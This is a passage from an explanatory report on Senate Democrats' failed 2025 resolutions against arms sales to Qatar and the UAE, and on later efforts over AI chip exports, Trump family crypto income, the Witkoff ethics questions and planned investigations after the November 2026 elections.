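A bigger difficulty was Murphy's own statement earlier that week that Qatar felt it had little choice about the jet, according to Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan Senate group votes down resolutions to stop Qatar, UAE arms sales* (2025). If so, blocking the drones would punish Qatar for giving in to Trump, while Trump kept the plane.

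Kaine had answered this when the senators filed the resolutions. He said the resolutions would make clear that bribing an American president was a fast way to poison a country's relationship with the United States, and that other governments should take notice. On this view, the penalty had to fall on the countries that paid, because the aim was to deter other countries from paying. That could work if foreign governments believed Congress would block arms sales to them, but they had little reason to believe it with Republicans in control of both chambers and a veto threat in place.

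James Risch of Idaho, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke last. He said Qatar hosted the largest American base in the Middle East and was the 12th-largest customer for US government arms sales. The UAE had fought alongside American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq, joined the coalition against ISIS, and in 2020 become the first Arab state to join the Abraham Accords, the agreements normalizing relations with Israel. He argued that the resolutions turned sales to close allies into "partisan politics".

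Risch didn't mention the crypto deal, the jet or Sudan. His point that the sales made military sense was hard to dispute, since Murphy had said that week that Congress might normally approve such deals. But Risch didn't answer Murphy's argument that Congress should withhold even a reasonable sale from a government that was enriching the president.

### The votes

The Senate rejected both motions to discharge by 39 to 56, with the same senators on each side both times. No Republican voted in favor, although several had expressed deep skepticism of Qatar. Rand Paul of Kentucky voted "present". Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Ruben Gallego, Jon Ossoff and Alex Padilla were absent.

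Five Democrats voted against both motions:

- Chris Coons of Delaware
- Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada
- Andy Kim of New Jersey
- Jacky Rosen of Nevada
- Elissa Slotkin of Michigan

Some news reports got the details wrong. Axios and the Washington Examiner's *Senate rejects Democratic resolutions to block Trump's military deals* both counted four Democrats, and the Examiner left out Rosen. Reuters' *US Senate rejects bids to block arms sales to Qatar, UAE* (2025) valued the UAE sale at $1.6 billion, but that is the total for all three UAE sales, and the Senate voted only on the Chinooks.

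If the five and the three absent Democrats had all voted yes, the motions would still have lost, 47 to 51. Even then, Murphy would have needed three of the 51 Republicans who voted no to switch sides.

Coons explained his vote the same day in *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolution of Disapproval Vote* (2025). He agreed that Trump's second term would be "the most corrupt in American history" and thanked his colleagues for drawing attention to it. But he said the resolutions would punish two partners that host more than 10,000 American troops, while "President Trump himself will feel no consequences." He added that the United States had negotiated the contracts years ago, and that breaking them would show other countries they could not rely on Congress either.

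The first argument is better than the one about contracts. The administration could not make a formal offer on the Chinooks until the review period had ended, so there should have been no signed contract for that sale to break, however long the talks had lasted.

Coons had supported this kind of resolution before, voting in December 2020 to disapprove sales of F-35 fighters and armed drones to the UAE. In *Sen. Coons opposes sale of new, advanced military equipment to UAE* (2020), he complained that the first Trump administration had not consulted Congress properly. He could have made a similar complaint in 2025, because the administration had bypassed Meeks's hold. But transport helicopters are less sensitive than stealth fighters, which may explain the difference.

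The other four did not speak in the debate. At least one of them, Kim, had also supported two resolutions against arms sales to Israel that April, according to *Senator Kim Statement on Prioritizing Enduring Peace and Security* (2025).

### What a win would have changed

A win on June 11 would only have brought the resolutions to the Senate floor. Both chambers would still have had to pass them, and the president would probably have vetoed them.

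Time was also short. The Chinook notice appeared in the Congressional Record on May 13, so the 30 days ended on June 12, the day after the vote. The notice for the Qatar drones appeared on March 26, and the 30 days ran out before Murphy filed his resolution. Congress can still pass a law to stop a sale at any time before delivery, but once the government has signed a contract, it may have to pay for breaking it.

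The UAE resolution covered six helicopters with their engines, radios, machine guns, training and support. Even if it had become law, BIS could have kept licensing chips for Abu Dhabi, the framework agreement would have stayed in place, and World Liberty would have kept earning interest on MGX's $2 billion.

The resolution could have affected the chips only indirectly. A large bipartisan vote might have persuaded the administration to add conditions to the chip deal, as Reagan gave up the Stingers, or persuaded the UAE that doing business with the president's family was weakening its support in Congress. The actual vote was unlikely to do either, because no Republican supported the resolution and five Democrats defected.

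### Since June 2025

Murphy does not appear to have forced another vote on arms for the UAE. The Congressional Record's index entry *Arms Export Control Act* lists no other motion to discharge a UAE resolution in 2025. It does list a November 20 request for unanimous consent on S. 935, a bill to prohibit arms sales to the UAE, but a single senator can block such a request by objecting.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared an emergency and sent Congress four notices of immediate arms sales to the UAE. The sales included air-to-air missiles, munitions for F-16s and a long-range radar. A week later Van Hollen, Sanders and Peter Welch of Vermont introduced *S.J. Res. 158* (2026) to disapprove of sales to the UAE. Murphy was not among the sponsors. The Senate can still vote on sales made under an emergency declaration, as it did with Trump's in 2019.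 But in mid-June 2026 the resolution was still in the Foreign Relations Committee, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

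## What else did senators try against the chip exports and the crypto income?

Other Senate efforts directly targeted the chip approvals and World Liberty's income, neither of which would have changed if senators had blocked the six helicopters. Warren led most of the work on chips, often with Republican partners, while Murphy mainly backed efforts on money and ethics.

### The chips

Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Before the votes of June 2025, she led a letter against the chip deals, and Van Hollen read from it in the debate, according to the Congressional Record. The signers wrote that Trump was giving up sensitive technology for "illusory promises of foreign investment". Van Hollen named four of them besides Warren: Coons, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and Jack Reed and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the Armed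 Services and Intelligence committees. He said there were others but did not mention Murphy. The letter was not binding, and the administration went ahead. Coons's signature helps explain his vote that day, because it shows that he opposed the chip deals even though he would not punish the UAE for them by withholding helicopters.

The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, would have been binding. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote it with Warren. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, a company seeking a license to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy them first and that it had no backlog of American orders. The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defense bill on October 9, 2025, by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes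 Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

Warren's office says the GAIN AI Act would have applied to the UAE, but that depends on the version. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes a version covering China, Russia and other adversaries, as well as any country hosting, or planning to host, one of their military or intelligence bases. That might have included the UAE, because American intelligence agencies had reportedly found signs of a Chinese military site at an Emirati port in 2021. The House bill was narrower. According to Digital Policy Alert's *GAIN AI Act of 2025 HR5885 introduced to House of Representatives*, its countries of concern were those in BIS's groups D:5 and E, and the UAE was then in D:3 and D:4.

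The House bill also offered an exemption from some licensing for chips that stayed under a trusted American company's control outside the countries of concern. That could have helped Microsoft equip its data centers in the UAE, which may help explain why Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act while the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported both companies' positions.

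The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). They kept it in the Senate's defense bill, but the House had left it out of its own, and the lawmakers who merged the two bills also left it out, as MeriTalk confirmed. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the outcome a massive win for Nvidia. Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

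Banks and Warren had also introduced it as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), with Schumer, Coons and the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick. Murphy was not one of the original sponsors. Party loyalty alone does not easily explain the defeat, since many Republicans had voted for the larger bill with this measure in it. But most of the measure's supporters were thinking about China and shortages at home, and a senator could vote for it without taking a view on World Liberty.

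Two later bills dealt more directly with diversion. Cotton and Warren sponsored the Chip Security Act in the Senate. An August 2025 text of the House version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before anyone exports them to a "foreign country", which includes the UAE. The requirement does not depend on whether the exporter needs a license, so it should also cover the chips that G42 can now receive without one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

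Location checks would help if someone moved chips from Abu Dhabi to China, but they would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting time on chips that stayed in Abu Dhabi, which American officials also feared.

Banks and Warren's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would require a license to export certain chips to "countries of concern". The House version would also let Congress review such a license for 30 days and block it, much as it can with an arms sale. Murphy had no such power over chips in June 2025. That power would help him with Abu Dhabi only if the UAE counted as a country of concern, which looks doubtful. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) lists Warren's work on export controls. It names the UAE as a target of the GAIN AI and Chip Security Acts, but mentions only China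 for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

In July 2026 the sponsors hoped to get both bills into the Senate's next defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. The GAIN AI Act had reached that stage the year before and then failed. The Senate did pass a more modest measure as a standalone bill in May 2026, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). It still needed approval from the House and the president, and it would not affect exports that BIS had approved.

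S. Res. 598 was the only chip measure about the UAE and Trump's business. Warren, Van Hollen, Kim and Slotkin introduced it after the Wall Street Journal reported the sale of 49% of World Liberty. It condemned the decision to let the UAE have advanced chips and called on Trump to reverse it. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026) reproduces Warren's speech of February 5, 2026, urging the Senate to pass the resolution. A simple resolution states the opinion of one chamber and has no legal force. Murphy was not a sponsor, although he gave his own speech on the subject that February. Trump did not reverse the decision, and in July BIS gave G42 even easier access.

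Kim and Slotkin had voted against Murphy's arms resolutions eight months earlier. The new reporting may have changed their minds about how serious the corruption was. They may also have preferred this measure because it criticized Trump's decision without affecting the US military relationship with the UAE.

### The crypto income

On June 11, 2025, the Senate was also working on a bill to regulate stablecoins, and Merkley used part of the arms debate to try to amend it. He needed every senator's consent to bring up an amendment at that stage. His first, number 2349, was meant to stop elected federal officials from profiting from stablecoins. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, blocked it by objecting. When Merkley asked why, Scott said he saw no clear evidence that anyone had broken the law.

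Merkley then tried amendment 2350, which covered both the executive and legislative branches and added memecoins, tokens with no reserves behind them. He compared Trump's memecoin to a digital baseball card and told the Senate that 220 buyers had spent about $148 million on it to get into a dinner with Trump. One buyer, the head of a freight company, had openly said he wanted a change in policy on freight between Mexico and the United States. Scott objected again, this time without giving a reason, and Merkley complained that the majority leader had promised an open amendment process.

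The Senate never voted on either amendment. Both would have been binding if they had passed with the stablecoin bill, which Trump signed without them that July as the GENIUS Act. The law gave the Trump family's largest new source of crypto income a federal legal framework while Democrats were trying to bar the president from profiting from it.

Murphy had already introduced the Modern Emoluments and Malfeasance Enforcement Act, or MEME Act, in May 2025. It would bar the president, the vice president, members of Congress, senior officials, and their spouses and dependent children from issuing, sponsoring or endorsing digital assets, among other investments. It has not become law.

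Even if it had, Murphy's bill might not have stopped the income from USD1. Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr. are adults, so the rule on dependent children would not apply to them. The president would have broken the law only by issuing, sponsoring or endorsing a token, and World Liberty says he has had no involvement in the company since taking office. A stricter bill would have to forbid officials from owning any share of an issuer or taking income from one.

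By July 2026 Warren wanted to hold up other crypto bills until Congress addressed the Trump family's profits, saying it "should not pass any crypto legislation" that let the president and his family go on profiting from crypto. This may be more effective than a separate ethics bill, because the crypto industry and the White House want some of that legislation and would have to make concessions to get it.

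In the same statement Warren said that Trump had made $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake, part of $1.4 billion in crypto income in 2025. The figure fits what reporters had found earlier. If about 75% of the $500 million price went to the Trump family, and Trump owned 70% of the family's company, his part would be

$500,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.70 = $262,500,000.

That is his share of the full price, including the half the buyers did not pay up front. If Warren's figure is for 2025, the buyers probably paid the second half after the inauguration, when the foreign emoluments clause applied to him.

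### Witkoff's stake and the demands for hearings

Murphy took a larger part in the inquiry into Steve Witkoff. On November 18, 2025, he and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House and the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics rules in the executive branch. Warren had begun the investigation and Murphy joined her, according to her office's *Warren, Murphy Investigate Ethics Conflicts Related to Trump's Envoy* (2025).

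Their questions came from Witkoff's financial disclosure form, which no agency ethics official had signed. In May 2025 World Liberty said that Witkoff was "fully divesting", but months later the White House said he was "still in the process". The form showed he had divested $120 million from one holding but didn't make clear which, so a reader could not tell how much of World Liberty he still owned, if any.

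The form also listed June 30, 2025 as the date of Witkoff's appointment and no earlier federal position. But Senator Chris Murphy's office points out that Witkoff was representing the administration in high-level meetings in Saudi Arabia and in negotiations over Gaza as early as January and February. The date could matter a great deal because the US and the UAE agreed their AI framework on May 15. If Witkoff held no federal position until the end of June, he could argue that the criminal conflict-of-interest law did not apply to him at the time of that agreement. That argument fails if he was already working for the government, as his diplomacy suggests.

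Murphy and Warren asked for answers by December 1 on whether Witkoff had sold his whole stake, whether he had received an ethics waiver, and what legal analysis officials had done of the UAE's investment and any link to the chips. As members of the minority, they could not compel a reply. The following February, the White House counsel stated publicly that Witkoff took no part in official matters affecting his own finances, but did not say whether he had sold his whole stake.

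In February 2026, all ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee responded to the Journal's report with a joint statement. They called the payments and chip approvals "a pay-to-play scheme" and promised to use every tool they had, "now—and when we are in the majority". *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Reports of Trump Family Bribe*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, lists Murphy among the signers, along with Coons and Rosen, who had voted against his resolutions. Of the five Democrats who voted no in June 2025, only Cortez Masto, who does not sit on the committee, neither signed the statement nor sponsored S. Res. 598.

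In late June 2026, Democratic senators Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Gary Peters, Dick Durbin and Ron Wyden asked the Republican chairs of four committees to hold hearings and make administration officials testify under oath about the Emirati investment and the decisions that followed it. Murphy did not sign, probably because the five who did were senior Democrats on those committees. The Defiant's *Senate Democrats Demand Hearings on $500M Trump-UAE-World Liberty Financial Deal* notes that it was up to the Republicans whether to hold the hearings.

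On July 10, the day BIS eased the rules for the UAE, Warren and other Democratic leaders again asked for hearings. She wanted testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. That month, Blumenthal held a public forum on the Trump family's crypto ventures. Senators in the minority can hold such a forum without the chair's permission, but they cannot make anyone attend.

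### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. Corruption was the top concern of the voters who removed the Republicans, according to PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026). Democrats expect to hold 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January (Stanton, *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies*, 2026).

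A majority can schedule hearings and subpoena records and witnesses from private companies as well as the government. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone. Senate rules are stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Under current rules, the Banking Committee, which would question Lutnick and Kessler, needs either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. Democrats should be able to win that vote if they stay united. The chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue subpoenas alone after notifying the senior Republican.

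Blumenthal, Murphy's fellow senator from Connecticut, will chair that subcommittee. On November 5 he wrote to World Liberty, Binance, the company behind Trump's memecoin and others, giving them until January 4, 2027 to hand over records he had already requested. If they refuse, he will consider "alternative measures", according to his office's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026). The records could include evidence missing from Murphy's case, such as messages about why MGX paid in USD1 or whether anyone discussed chips while negotiating the 49% stake.

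In the House, Robert Garcia of California, who will chair the Oversight Committee, has told Trump and members of his family to preserve documents about World Liberty. In *‘Lawyer up’*, Gioino (2026) expects the company to be among the first targets. House Democrats are also setting up a task force on corruption under Joe Neguse of Colorado. Murphy does not appear to have announced a plan of his own since the election.

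The investigators may still struggle to get what they ask for. The conservative lawyer Jonathan Turley told Stanton that privilege protects many of the targets, that two years is little time for court fights, and that Trump's own administration would have to prosecute anyone for contempt. These obstacles are a bigger problem for subpoenas to the White House than for those to World Liberty. A private company cannot claim executive privilege for itself, and the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against it without the Justice Department's help. The investigations subcommittee did this in 2016 against the chief executive of the website Backpage. The law that allows such suits does not let the Senate sue executive branch officials who refuse to comply in their official capacity.

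Congress also cannot make the Justice Department bring charges, and Trump can pardon anyone accused of a federal crime. Former prosecutors told Stanton that a full record could still be useful to a later administration or to state prosecutors, whose cases a federal pardon would not affect. Most federal white-collar crimes must be charged within five years, so a Justice Department under a new president would have about a year to act on a payment made in January 2025. White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis called the planned inquiries "sham investigations".

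New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. Trump could then veto them, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Murphy's MEME Act faces both obstacles. The Arms Export Control Act protects resolutions against arms sales from a filibuster, so Murphy could now win the kind of vote he lost in 2025, but Trump could still veto the resolution.

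Democrats will have more leverage over bills that Trump wants or needs, including crypto legislation, government funding and the defense bill. The House Republican majority that kept the GAIN AI Act out of its defense bill in 2025 will be gone. Hearings could also influence BIS before any of these bills pass. G42's license-free access to chips lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it, so the new chairs will have three months to question Lutnick and Kessler before that date.
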